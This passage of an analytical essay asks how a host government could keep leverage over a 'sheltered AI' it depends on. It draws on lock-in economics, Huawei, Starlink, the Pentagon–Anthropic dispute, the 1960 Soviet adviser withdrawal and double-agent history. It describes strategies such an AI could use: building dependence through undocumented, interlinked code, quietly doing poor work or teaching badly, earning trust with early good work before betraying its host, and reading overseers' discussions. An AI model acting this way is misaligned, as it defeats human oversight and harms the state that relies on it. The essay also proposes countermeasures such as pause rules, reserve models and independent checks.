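OpenAI has a rule that removes part of this choice. When its monitors flag a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they page the responsible teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Fortune (2026) describes the pause as automatic and reports that Anthropic has built a similar tool. OpenAI's teams are expected to pause when in doubt, but a dependent host using the formula would leave the power on until it was 60% sure.

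The rule suits activities that a company can pause with little disruption. Suppose the autocracy stopped everything after each unresolved alarm. If it had ten false alarms a year and each caused a tenth of the full disruption, it would lose 40, twice what the AI's work is worth. It could reasonably apply the rule to weapons design but would need stronger evidence before stopping payments.

Schelling also pointed out that a threat becomes more believable when the person making it hands the decision to an agent whose instructions he can't easily change. The head of state could give the commander at each data centre a standing order to cut the power unless inspectors visit every week and approve another week of operation. Chips that need regularly renewed permission to run, like those Hendrycks and colleagues want, would build the same idea into hardware. Axios reports that versions of this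 technology exist but would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them.

Such an order would still work if the AI controlled the telephones or if the head of state lost his nerve. But it could also cut the power by mistake. A snowstorm that kept the inspectors from reaching the dam could shut down half the country's computing, and a foreign government that learned of the arrangement could cause a blackout by delaying the inspectors. The order would also give each commander leverage over the head of state, since an officer who may stop the payment system without asking anyone can demand a good deal for leaving it on.

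## How an indispensable supplier gains power over its customer

The dependent host couldn't credibly threaten to cut off the AI's electricity, because it would be too hard to get the AI's work done another way. Companies and ministries come to depend on ordinary suppliers in the same way, and economists have a fairly good account of how this happens.

### The price of leaving

A switching cost is what a customer loses by changing supplier, apart from what the new supplier charges. A ministry that changes its accounting software has to move its records, retrain its clerks and put up with mistakes for a few months. Farrell and Klemperer (2007), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, describe a common pattern in which suppliers offer a bargain to win customers, then charge them more once they would lose a lot by leaving.

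Suppose a customer values a service at 200 a year more than the customer pays for it. A rival offers an equally good service on the same terms, but switching would cost 50. The supplier can worsen its terms by almost 50 before the customer would do better to leave. If there were no rival, the supplier could worsen them by almost 200.

Let $v$ be the yearly value of the service on the original terms, $v_R$ the value of the best alternative and $s$ the cost of moving to it. A customer who looks one year ahead stays as long as the worsening $w$ satisfies

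$$w < v - v_R + s$$

If the rival's service is worth only 160, the limit rises from 50 to 90. If there is no rival and stopping would cause 40 of disruption, the limit is 240. The customer would then keep a service that left it almost 40 worse off than if it had never signed up.

The customer pays the switching cost once, but the bad terms return every year, so an autocrat who plans only months ahead is easy to exploit. If switching costs 50, a customer who always looks one year ahead will stay as long as the yearly loss is below 50, and could lose nearly 200 over four years. A customer who looked five years ahead would leave once the yearly loss passed 10.

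Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978) studied a related problem, hold-up, in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*. One party invests in something that is worth much less outside the relationship, and the other then demands better terms. In their example, a printer installs a press for a publisher who has agreed to pay $5,500 a day, while the next best customer would pay only $3,500. Once the press is in place, the publisher can cut its payment by almost $2,000 a day without making it worthwhile for the printer to switch customers.

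Here the customer exploits the supplier, so hold-up could also hurt a sheltered AI that had spent a year learning one government's habits. Klein and colleagues' main remedy is for one party to own both sides of the deal. The host already owns the chips and has a copy of the weights, but this doesn't guarantee that the AI will do its best work.

Competition at the start may not protect the customer later, as Oliver Williamson explained in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985). Many firms can bid for a contract, but only the winner learns the customer's business, so by renewal the customer may have just one realistic supplier. Williamson called this the "fundamental transformation". The autocracy could have tried several published models in its first month, when none had worked with its ministries. By the third year, the sheltered AI would have much more experience with those ministries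 than any replacement.

### How a state gets locked in

Data formats are the simplest source of lock-in. If the AI stores the state's tax records in a format of its own design, any replacement has to convert them first, and an error in the conversion could leave thousands of people with the wrong bill.

Staff skills take longer to replace. Some of the software testers the finance ministry dismissed will have emigrated or forgotten what they knew, and the ministry can't train new ones in a few weeks.

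Linked systems are hard to replace one at a time. The AI may have connected the payment system to the tax office, the customs service and the army's payroll, each connection saving somebody work. A new payment system would then have to work with all three on its first day.

The government may also have code that only the AI understands. The AI can write more code in a night than the country's remaining engineers can read in a year. The engineers can see that the payment system works, but they don't know why, so they can't safely change it.

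Britain had this last problem with Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment. From 2010, a centre in Oxfordshire inspected Huawei's code for the British authorities. In 2018 the centre's oversight board reported that it could give only limited assurance that the equipment was secure. Among other problems, inspectors couldn't reliably confirm that the code they had read was the code running in the network.

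### Removing Huawei

In January 2020, the British government decided to let Huawei supply up to 35% of the less sensitive parts of the country's 5G networks. In May, the United States restricted Huawei's access to chips made with American technology, and British security officials concluded that they could no longer vouch for its future products. On 14 July, the government banned operators from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year and gave them until the end of 2027 to remove what they had.

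Oliver Dowden, the minister responsible, told Parliament that the year's restrictions on Huawei would delay 5G by two to three years and cost up to £2 billion. BT and Vodafone, two of the largest operators, had just warned members of Parliament that removing Huawei's equipment much faster would leave customers without a signal. BT later missed an end-of-2023 deadline to remove Huawei's equipment from the core of its network, although it had nearly finished.

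The United States had less Huawei equipment, most of it in the networks of small rural companies. In 2020 Congress set aside $1.9 billion to help them replace equipment from Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese manufacturer. By 2022 approved claims totalled about $5 billion, so the government could repay only about 40%. Some companies warned that they might have to shut down parts of their networks. Congress authorised the missing $3 billion in December 2024.

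Huawei had leverage because replacing it was expensive and slow. But the masts kept working while the operators replaced them, and Ericsson and Nokia sold alternatives. Both governments could also leave most of the cost to others, at least until the American companies asked to be reimbursed. The United States had leverage over everyone involved because Huawei needed its technology.

### Starlink in Ukraine

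Ukraine had no comparable alternative to Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's SpaceX. A Ukrainian minister publicly asked Musk for help on 26 February 2022, two days after Russia's full-scale invasion began, and SpaceX switched on the service within hours. Ukrainian units soon relied on it to communicate and direct drones.

In October 2022, CNN reported that SpaceX had told the Pentagon it couldn't keep paying for Starlink service in Ukraine indefinitely and put the cost of the next twelve months at nearly $400 million. Musk then said SpaceX would go on paying. In June 2023, the Pentagon confirmed that it had a contract with the company for the service.

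Musk's handling of Starlink coverage in 2022 is disputed. Walter Isaacson wrote in a 2023 biography that Musk had ordered engineers to switch off Starlink near Crimea as Ukrainian sea drones approached the Russian fleet. Musk replied that the service had never been on there and that he had refused an urgent request to activate it. Isaacson then corrected his account. In July 2025, Reuters cited people familiar with the order who said Musk had coverage cut in parts of southern Ukraine during a counteroffensive in late September 2022. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

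Even by Musk's account, a company's owner decided whether an ally of his government could carry out an attack. Ukraine had little to threaten him with. The American government had more influence because it was SpaceX's regulator and one of its largest customers. Just Security's *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend* treats Musk's power over coverage as a preview of the leverage that private companies will gain from dependence on AI. The case resembles that of a sheltered AI in the customer's lack of alternatives, but much less in physical control, because Ukraine couldn't reach SpaceX's satellites, while the autocracy has soldiers inside both data centres.

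### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026, the Pentagon tried to remove a capable AI model, Anthropic's Claude, from its systems. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the background. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of the model. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

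Pete Hegseth, the department's secretary, met the company on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said that he had many other vendors, who would never hold "any veto power" over the department. He said that if Anthropic didn't give in within three days, he would either declare it a supply chain risk and shut it out of defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. A customer that can manage without its supplier could carry out the first threat but would have little reason to make the second.

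Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth gave his department six months to comply. The next day, the United States and Israel attacked Iran. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic complained in court that the Pentagon was requiring it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while forbidding other contractors to use it.

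The removal took a little over seven months. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described a fast-tracked migration still under way in September. In early October, about a month after the deadline, the Pentagon told the BBC that it had stopped using Claude. People familiar with the work said it had still been in use the week before, including in operations against Iran (MyJoyOnline, *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*). The removal was difficult partly because Claude was deeply integrated into Maven, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown researcher and former defence official, said the delay showed that such systems "are not just plug and play".

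Palantir, which operates Maven, gave a more positive account. Belfiore's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* (2026) reports that Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the change hadn't disrupted operations. Palantir sells the platform, so it has an interest in saying this.

Two courts reached different results under different laws. On 27 August, the California court ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism, though the Pentagon remained free to choose another vendor. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation by two votes to one. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that training Claude to have restrictions counted as manipulating the product, whatever the motive. The majority also accepted the Pentagon's decision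 to make a "clean break" rather than conduct a slow and uncertain review of each system that used Claude. The dissenting judge objected that the government could now designate any contractor that enforced restrictions it disliked.

The September decision was still the latest ruling in late November. Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Two days later, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case.

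Anthropic had leverage because Claude was good and the Pentagon had built it into important work. But once the Pentagon had deployed the model, the company couldn't access it or directly see how it was used. The California court found that Anthropic could enforce its two restrictions only by contract. The company's remaining technical influence was over how it trained the model and, at least in theory, over updates. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) says this influence was enough for the appeals court to uphold the designation.

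The Pentagon had leverage because it could sign contracts with OpenAI, Google and xAI, and because its ban also reached Anthropic's business with other defence contractors. Anthropic told the court that it might lose hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. It could apparently afford the loss, since investors reportedly valued it at more than $900 billion after the ban. Both sides had good alternatives to a deal, and neither gave in.

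### A supplier without owners or other customers

These three suppliers were companies, and a sheltered AI differs from a company in ways that affect its leverage.

| | Huawei | SpaceX | Anthropic | Sheltered AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can put pressure on it | Chinese and American governments | American government, owners | American government, courts, owners | The host, and any state that can reach its copies |
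| Other customers | Many | Many | Many | None, unless a copy serves someone else |
| Can the customer use the product against the supplier's wishes? | Yes, while the equipment lasts | No | Yes, within what the model will do | Only if the AI cooperates |
| Alternatives | Ericsson and Nokia | None comparable in 2022 | Several | Published models, probably weaker |

A dissatisfied customer can turn to a supplier's owners or the courts, and perhaps to its home government, although that government can also make matters worse. Fried's *Who Governs the Machine?* describes how Washington ordered Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to suspend foreigners' access to two new models. The company couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Washington lifted the restrictions within weeks, but European governments had learned that a supplier they depended on could be forced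 to cut them off overnight. No foreign government could order a sheltered AI to cut off its host, but its host also couldn't rely on one to make the AI treat it fairly.

Anthropic could survive losing the Pentagon as a customer, but a sheltered AI can't risk stopping work altogether. It would do better to ask for concessions that the host would find slightly easier to accept than replacing it, such as more running time for the AI's own purposes or fewer inspections. A company that cheats one customer may also scare off the others, but an AI with a single customer doesn't face that risk.

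The AI can also create the dependence on purpose. Ordinary vendors do this too, when they choose awkward data formats or sell products that work only with each other. But a vendor has to persuade the customer's engineers, while in the autocracy the AI would be doing much of the engineers' work. It could leave its code undocumented and link systems unnecessarily. If the finance minister asked whether he still needed his testers, it could truthfully tell him that they found fewer flaws than it did.

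A well-meaning AI might do all of this to work faster, so its motives would be hard to judge from the result. The operators could instead test how replaceable it is. Every few months, they could ask a few engineers to rebuild one program the AI had written, using another developer's model. If the engineers failed, the government would know that it was becoming dependent, even if it didn't know why.

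Anthropic's chief executive repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. A sheltered AI that wanted to keep its compute would have a strong reason to make its replacement difficult. The autocracy may therefore need longer than the Pentagon's seven months to switch, although Claude was running inside a much larger organisation.

### Governments that paid to leave

A defender of the host could reply that governments do replace suppliers they depend on when they are worried enough about spying or sabotage. Britain accepted years of delay to its mobile networks. The United States eventually paid more than twice what it had first set aside, and the Pentagon gave up a model it was using in a war. A company comparing costs over a single year would probably have kept its supplier in all three cases.

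This is fairly good evidence that lock-in doesn't make a government powerless. But all three had acceptable replacements, plenty of money and a supplier whose product kept working while they removed it. Ukraine had no comparable replacement for Starlink and kept using it. The autocracy has few engineers who could install a published model, and the sheltered AI might start working badly as soon as it learned of the plan to replace it.

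The host can prepare for this while relations are still good. After the oil crisis of 1973, according to Just Security, industrial countries founded the International Energy Agency and agreed to hold emergency reserves. The host's equivalent would be a second model that already knows the ministries' systems and a staff able to run it. Suppose this reserve costs 10 a year and cuts the switching cost from 50 to 15. If the second model is as good as the first, the AI can worsen its terms by only 15 instead of 50, so the reserve saves the government up to 25 a year after its cost. If the second model is worth 40 less, the limits are 55 with the reserve and 90 without it, and the saving is the same.

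A reserve also helps if the supplier leaves first, as the Soviet Union did when it withdrew its technical advisers from China in 1960. Britain and the Pentagon, by contrast, could choose when to start replacing their suppliers.

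## The Soviet withdrawal of technical advisers from China in 1960

In July 1960, the Soviet Union told China it was withdrawing all its technical advisers. The last of those in the nuclear industry left on 23 August, taking important blueprints with them. China had no other supplier because Western governments were enforcing a trade embargo against it. China tested an atomic bomb just over four years after the advisers left.

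### What the advisers did

China's Communist government took power in 1949 and wanted heavy industry quickly, but it had few people who could build it. The Soviet Union agreed to supply copies of whole Soviet factories. *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development* (Giorcelli and Li, 2026) puts the programme's value at about 46% of China's GDP in 1949. Soviet experts chose the sites, directed construction and trained the staff. Engineers took classes in mathematics and physics, and supervisors learned quality control. Jawaharlal Nehru, India's prime minister, noticed on a visit to the steelworks at Anshan that Chinese experts ran the whole process. He said the British and Americans never let Indians manage the most important machinery in India.

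China depended heavily on this help. Machines and experts almost always arrived late, and Moscow often didn't answer Chinese complaints about it.

The armed forces learned faster. *Between Aid and Restriction* (Shen and Xia, 2012) uses Chinese and Russian archives to trace Soviet help with missiles and nuclear weapons. In January 1958, Soviet soldiers began teaching a Chinese artillery unit to use the R-2, a missile the Soviet army had already retired. The Soviet soldiers gave individual lessons for three months, then the Chinese ran the courses themselves. By late July, 1,357 Chinese soldiers could operate the missiles.

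Soviet specialists helped China's nuclear programme find uranium, build a research reactor and design its plants. But Moscow restricted what they could teach. Each lecturer could discuss only his own part of a 1951 bomb design. Some advisers in China had no clear instructions about what was secret, and according to a 1957 report to the Soviet leadership, they were cautious and repeated what the Chinese had already read in newspapers.

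### From the nuclear agreement to the recall

On 15 October 1957, the Soviet Union promised China a teaching model of an atomic bomb with blueprints, equipment for enriching uranium, and sample missiles. Shen and Xia think Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was repaying Chinese leader Mao Zedong for supporting him after rivals tried to remove him that June. However, the Wilson Center's *The Secret Negotiations of N.S. Khrushchev and Mao Zedong, July-August 1958* dates Khrushchev's decision to share bomb technology to the spring, before that crisis. Gratitude may therefore better explain the agreement's generosity than Khrushchev's initial decision to help.

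In the summer of 1958, China shelled an island held by the rival Chinese government in Taiwan without consulting Moscow. Khrushchev began to fear that Mao would draw him into a war with the United States. The model bomb sat in guarded railway wagons for months while Soviet officials found reasons not to send it. In June 1959, the Soviet leadership wrote that it was suspending delivery to avoid endangering talks with the West on banning nuclear tests. It offered to reconsider in two years and argued that China would lose nothing by waiting, since it couldn't produce the material for a bomb before then.

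Shen and Xia see this as a warning, because the Soviet Union went on sending other military specialists. China reacted as though the help might end altogether. In July 1959, Premier Zhou Enlai told the officials in charge that China would start from the beginning and allow eight years to build the bomb. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), the weapons institute began exploring the science of the bomb in early 1960. By the time the advisers left, China had spent months preparing to manage without them.

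Some nuclear specialists received orders to leave before the formal recall. In Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Note, the Soviet Embassy in Beijing to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (1960), the Soviet government complained that Chinese officials gave its experts political pamphlets, pressed them to argue against their own party and ignored their advice. It said some officials had burned the experts' documents in front of others. It also said it had offered to recall the experts in 1956–57 and 1958, and that China had asked them to stay both times. Khrushchev (1960) told his East German allies much the same in *Letter, Khrushchev to the Central Committee of The Socialist Unity Party*, but his letter isn't independent confirmation.

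The usual figures for the withdrawal come from the *People's Daily*, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper. In December 1963, it reported that Moscow had withdrawn 1,390 experts, torn up 343 contracts and supplements, and cancelled 257 scientific and technical projects. The recall note covers all the experts but gives no numbers. The figure of 1,390 is at least compatible with the Soviet foreign ministry's count of 5,092 technical personnel who worked in China between 1952 and 1959, since many of them would have gone home by 1960. The 257 scientific and technical projects aren't comparable with the 139 industrial projects in the programme of Soviet-built factories, each of which included several plants.

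Chinese and Russian counts sometimes differ. A former vice minister remembered more than 1,000 Soviet specialists in China's nuclear ministry, but Russian sources give 640 for the nuclear programme. The newspaper's totals are plausible, but they are one side's figures, published during an open quarrel with Moscow.

### Machines with and without training

The advisers left during the Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign to industrialise rapidly with mass labour. The campaign led to a famine that killed tens of millions of people by most estimates. The famine had begun by 1959, so the withdrawal didn't start it. National production figures for the following years combine the effects of both events, so it would be unsafe to blame the whole decline on Moscow.

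Steel is a better comparison. Giorcelli and Li followed 304 plants that were supposed to receive Soviet machines and training. What each had received by 1960 depended largely on accidents and delays. Three plants, at Baotou, Tangshan and Taiyuan, were meant to copy the same plant in Volgograd. A fire destroyed the furnace intended for Taiyuan. The Soviet instructors arrived late, partly because their translators were slow to learn Chinese, and they had trained only the workers at Baotou when Moscow recalled them.

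An American specialist who visited in the early 1960s found Baotou making high-quality steel. Tangshan had equally modern equipment, but its workers copied Soviet designs without understanding them and had to scrap a lot of what they made. Taiyuan was still using old Chinese equipment.

| Received by 1960 | Plants | Later performance |
|---|---|---|
| Machines and training | 98 | About 20% ahead of the machines-only plants within 20 years, and about 50% ahead after 40 |
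| Machines only | 91 | Ahead of the plants with neither for six years, but the lead then shrank and was no longer detectable after 20 |
| Neither | 115 | Continued with Chinese equipment |

All three groups lived through the Great Leap Forward, and Giorcelli and Li found that differences in exposure to it didn't explain the results. Their comparison shows how much longer the benefits lasted where the advisers had taught people. The trained plants developed new ways of making steel and replaced their Soviet machines when these became obsolete, while China was still largely closed to foreign technology. The comparison can't show how much China lost overall, because no plant kept its advisers after 1960.

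A ministry whose payment system only the AI understands is in Tangshan's position. The system might run well for a while after the AI stopped helping. But software needs updating whenever someone finds a flaw or the tax law changes, so it would probably stop running well much sooner than a steel furnace would.

The withdrawal did less harm to work that Chinese staff had already mastered. On 5 November 1960, less than three months after the last nuclear advisers left, China launched its first short-range ballistic missile. Many of the students China had sent to the Soviet Union came home and, according to *Soviet experts in Chinese Academy of Sciences*, became the core researchers in their scientific fields.

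### How China finished the bomb

The nuclear industry suffered more. Shen and Xia report that the Soviet Union had promised to help with 30 nuclear projects. By September 1960, only nine were complete, and nine had to shut down because Soviet equipment and materials were missing. Chinese engineers often had to restart unfinished work from the beginning.

China had a research reactor, designs for several plants and lecture notes on how a bomb works. About 260 Chinese had also trained in nuclear engineering and design. But China had no model bomb, and Moscow had not shared how to make the barriers that were essential to China's enrichment plant. The plant separated the uranium needed for a bomb by pushing uranium gas through extremely small holes in these barriers. China also had to solve many of the problems of its nuclear fuel plant alone.

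The government took staff and facilities for the nuclear programme from the rest of the country. In July 1961, during the famine, the party leadership ordered 86 senior scientists and engineers to move to the nuclear ministry. It also gave the ministry several instrument factories, two technical schools, a team of experienced coal miners and the use of a Beijing hospital. According to the Nuclear Museum, China feared an attack on its nuclear sites because the Soviet Union knew exactly where they were, so it built a new secret weapons-design centre with many underground buildings.

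China tested its first bomb on 16 October 1964 at Lop Nur, in the western desert. *Chinese Becomes A Nuclear Nation* gives its yield as 25 kilotons. Zhou had allowed eight years for the work, but the test came a little over five years after his decision.

Historians disagree about how much credit the Soviet Union deserves for China's bomb. An official Chinese history describes it as the work of Chinese scientists alone, but *Reconsidering “Eternal Brotherhood”* (Ichikawa, 2019) questions that account. Soviet leaders claimed to have saved China at least 15 years, whereas *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* argues that the aid was patchy and became a hindrance. The evidence best fits Shen and Xia's view that China couldn't have tested a bomb in 1964 without Soviet help, and that the withdrawal may have delayed the test but came far too late to prevent it.

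### What Moscow gained by leaving

Khrushchev had several reasons to withdraw the advisers. He had defeated his rivals at home and needed Mao's support less. He wanted to keep nuclear secrets from an ally he considered reckless, and Chinese officials were trying to turn the advisers against him. If he mainly wanted to punish China or protect secrets, the withdrawal partly succeeded.

The withdrawal failed to change Chinese policy. Moscow had asked China in 1958 to support a ban on nuclear testing and received no reply. When the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain agreed on a partial ban in 1963, Zhou called it "a huge swindle". China also hurried to repay its Soviet loans, although it could have taken ten years. Shen and Xia quote Aleksei Brezhnev, a secretary at the Soviet embassy, who thought even the 1959 refusal had been a blunder. He wrote that it had come too late to stop the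 Chinese bomb and had left Moscow with no leverage.

Moscow had gained a little more while withdrawal was still only a possibility. By the Soviet account, China asked the experts to stay when Moscow offered to recall them in 1958. Later that year, China captured an unexploded American missile and wouldn't let the Soviet Union examine it. Khrushchev withdrew an offer of material on a newer Soviet missile. Several months later, China reluctantly handed over the American missile without its guidance sensor. These concessions were small, and China didn't change its foreign policy to get more help, but it had a reason to give Moscow something while it still expected further deliveries.

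A simple calculation shows why a teacher's threat to leave weakens over time. Suppose the advisers could teach everything the host needs in five years, and the host would take three years to work out alone what they teach in one. If they leave after $t$ years, they delay the host by

$$3(5-t) - (5-t) = 2(5-t)$$

years. That is ten years at the beginning, four after three years of teaching, and nothing at the end. The threat is strongest before the advisers have taught anything.

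Making the threat also encourages the host to prepare. China used the 13 months between the letter about the model bomb and the recall note to reorganise its nuclear programme. If Moscow had kept promising the bomb until its experts left, their departure would probably have done more damage.

### A helper that teaches no one

The sheltered AI in the autocracy does the ministries' work itself, so its threat to stop needn't weaken over time. If it teaches nobody, $t$ in the calculation above stays at zero, and stopping would delay the host by ten years no matter how long the AI had served. The delay would grow if the ministries dismissed the experts who might have worked things out without the AI.

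The government could require the AI to explain the design of every important program to a team of engineers, who would then repair a deliberately broken copy without its help. This takes people who have time to learn. In 1956, the Chinese leadership assigned more than 3,000 graduates to nuclear work and transferred nearly 7,000 officials, technicians and workers to join them. But the autocracy's few remaining engineers may be too busy to study systems that already work.

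The AI could also teach badly on purpose. The Chinese realised that their Soviet teachers were holding back. Nie Rongzhen, who directed the weapons programme, complained that Moscow wanted China to copy outdated equipment. The autocracy's engineers may find it harder to notice that the AI is holding back, because even an honest explanation of complicated code can be confusing. Unlike the Chinese in 1960, however, they can ask another developer's model to check the explanation.

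Moscow could call its advisers home, where they had other work to do. An AI with a copy abroad would be closer to that position, but an AI without one can only refuse to work, on machines that belong to the host. The operators could then restart a version saved before the dispute, which China couldn't do with a Soviet engineer. The restarted version might refuse for the same reasons, but the government would lose little by trying. An open strike is therefore riskier for the AI than quietly doing poor work.

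The Soviet nuclear specialists took about two months to leave, and some gave important documents to their Chinese colleagues before they went. A sheltered AI could stop work in every ministry within a second, and copies of the same model might be less likely than a thousand engineers to include a few that would help the host state anyway.

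## Intelligence services deceived by agents they thought they controlled

China's leaders knew that their Soviet advisers worked for Moscow, but the head of state in the imagined autocracy can't be as sure about his AI. It may serve him, its own goals or a foreign government, and its reports could look equally good in each case. Intelligence services have this problem with double agents, spies who appear to work for one service while another controls them.

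### True reports that arrive too late

During the Second World War, the British security service MI5 took over nearly all of Germany's spies in Britain and used them to send misleading reports to Germany. It called this the Double-Cross System. Its best agent was Juan Pujol García, a Spaniard codenamed Garbo, who persuaded the Germans that he ran a spy network that eventually had 27 sub-agents, all of whom he had invented.

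Garbo would soon have lost the Germans' trust if he had sent only lies, so MI5 also gave him true information that the Germans couldn't use. In November 1942, he wrote that a convoy had left Scotland, apparently for the Mediterranean. The letter was postmarked before the Allied landings in North Africa, but MI5 delayed it until the landings had begun. The Germans replied that his reports had come too late but were magnificent. On 9 June 1944, he told them that the Normandy landings were a diversion from a bigger attack near Calais. The Germans kept strong forces near Calais for weeks.

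In *Observations on the Double Agent*, a 1962 article for the CIA's internal journal, Begoum calls true information passed through a double agent "build-up" material. A service often passes it first because the victim more readily accepts later deceptions from an agent he respects.

A small calculation shows why build-up works. Suppose a case officer, the person who runs an agent, thinks at first that the agent is as likely to be genuine as controlled. He expects 90% of a genuine agent's reports to prove correct, but only 50% of a controlled agent's. After ten correct reports in a row, he puts the odds that the agent is genuine at

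$$\left(\frac{0.9}{0.5}\right)^{10} \approx 357$$

to 1. But if the enemy chooses its build-up carefully, 90% of a controlled agent's reports will prove correct too. The ratio is then 1, and the ten reports have told the case officer nothing. If the enemy's reports are correct 95% of the time, a perfect record even counts slightly against the agent, and the chance that he is genuine falls to about 37%.

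The AI's first year of work for the autocracy has the same weakness as evidence of loyalty. An AI that meant to betray the government later would have good reason to work well at first. The government would learn more from jobs that a disloyal AI would prefer to do badly, such as tracing its own copies abroad or training engineers to manage without it.

The Germans also helped MI5 deceive them, because the questions they sent their agents revealed what they didn't know. From late 1941, the British could read many of the coded messages of the Abwehr, German military intelligence, and see which lies it believed. John Masterman, who chaired the committee in charge, wrote in *The Double-Cross System* (1972) that Britain "actively ran and controlled the German espionage system in this country". The sheltered AI could have both advantages, because ministries send it questions all day and, if it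 guards the government's networks, it may be able to read what ministers say about its answers.

### The KGB officer on the night train

In June 1985, the CIA officer Aldrich Ames sold the KGB, the Soviet security service, the names of more than a dozen people who were spying for the United States. The KGB arrested them over the next two years and then needed to stop the CIA from looking for a traitor among its own staff. In the CIA's *Studies in Intelligence* (2025), Alexander Orleans uses published accounts to reconstruct one of the methods the KGB used to do this.

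In May 1987, Aleksandr Zhomov approached the CIA's Moscow chief on the night train to Leningrad and offered to spy. He supervised the KGB teams that followed CIA officers around Moscow, so he was the kind of source the CIA wanted most. Many CIA officers also believed that the KGB never used its own staff officers as bait, because one of them might really defect. Orleans thinks Ames probably told the KGB about this belief.

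Zhomov gave the CIA an accurate list of the agents it had lost, but blamed the losses on clever KGB surveillance and careless CIA work. He also warned that the KGB was about to send a series of false volunteers, who began to appear in July. The CIA knew they were false but worked with them anyway, because turning them away might have cast suspicion on Zhomov. Handling them soon took up most of the Moscow station's time.

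The CIA had plenty of warning signs. After the first few deliveries, Zhomov produced nothing that would have hurt the KGB. He decided when to make contact, about once a month, and no CIA officer questioned him at length in person. He said he wanted to leave the Soviet Union but never asked when he could go. Counterintelligence officers wanted to ask him harder questions, but some managers worried that this would "make him mad". In November 1989, a Soviet defector who knew Zhomov described him as happily married, although Zhomov had given his failing marriage as a reason for spying.

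By April 1990, the five people at headquarters who followed the case were taking informal votes on Zhomov, and only about half the votes went in his favour. The CIA then gave him an altered American passport and a route out through Estonia, but he never used them. A few days after the date set for his escape, the CIA's new Moscow chief saw Zhomov working openly with the team that was following the chief.

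That test worked because the KGB couldn't let Zhomov pass it without giving up an officer who knew its secrets. It came three years into the case and showed the KGB an escape route. CIA managers had never entirely believed Zhomov, but he offered an answer to the question that worried them most. Paul Redmond, a former CIA counterintelligence chief whom Orleans quotes, described officers who refused to believe that their agents might be controlled, "particularly when promotions were involved".

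The autocracy's chief operator would have a similar conflict of interest. He owes his position to the AI's success, so if a weapons design failed, he would probably blame the difficulty of the problem before suspecting sabotage. The head of state could reduce this bias by having a separate team check the AI's work and promoting its members for finding faults.

### Captured radios and a false conspiracy

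In March 1942, the Germans captured Huub Lauwers in The Hague. He was a radio operator for the Special Operations Executive (SOE), the British organisation that supported resistance in occupied Europe. Hermann Giskes of the Abwehr made him keep transmitting. Lauwers left out his security check, which was a deliberate mistake he was supposed to make to show London he was free.

SOE had given its agents these checks for this situation, but its Dutch section carried on as though nothing were wrong. It told Lauwers where the next agents would parachute in, and the Germans were waiting for them. By mid-1943, SOE had sent about fifty agents into German hands, and most of them died in captivity.

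Leo Marks, SOE's head of codes, wrote in *Between Silk and Cyanide* (1998) that he became suspicious because the Dutch agents made almost no coding mistakes. Agents in other countries often made them because they worked in fear and in a hurry. The Dutch messages were too good, like the controlled agent's reports in the calculation above. Marks couldn't persuade his superiors to stop the operation.

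Two of the captured agents, Pieter Dourlein and Ben Ubbink, escaped from prison in August 1943 and reached Switzerland that November. The Germans had meanwhile radioed London that the two men had changed sides, and the British locked them up when they reached England. On 1 April 1944, Giskes sent SOE a sarcastic farewell about their long cooperation.

The Germans had complete physical control of Lauwers, and he still managed to signal that something was wrong. Begoum notes that several captured Soviet, British and German agents did the same. So a host can't assume that guarding a building will keep the AI inside from communicating with the outside world. SOE had a good warning system, but its mistake was that it didn't require anyone to stop when the system gave a warning.

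The Soviet secret police had begun an even more ambitious deception in 1921, when they created a fake underground movement, later known as the Trust, that claimed to be preparing to restore the monarchy. Russian exiles and several foreign intelligence services believed it was real. The exiles put off their own attacks because the Trust told them to be patient. In September 1925, it lured Sidney Reilly, a former British agent, across the Finnish border, and the secret police shot him that November.

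According to later Polish accounts, Poland's leader Józef Piłsudski tested the Trust by asking for the Soviet army's mobilisation plan, and judged what he received to be a forgery. But the Trust survived until April 1927, when Eduard Opperput, one of the men who ran it, fled to Finland and exposed it. Some historians suspect that the secret police sent him to close the operation on their own terms.

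### Cuba and East Germany

On 6 June 1987, Major Florentino Aspillaga, a Cuban intelligence officer stationed in Czechoslovakia, drove an embassy car to Vienna and surrendered to American diplomats. He told the CIA that nearly every spy it had recruited in Cuba since the early 1960s had really worked for Fidel Castro, Anderson and Van Atta report in *CIA, Cubans in Looking-Glass War*. Their false reports had reached Presidents Ford, Carter and Reagan.

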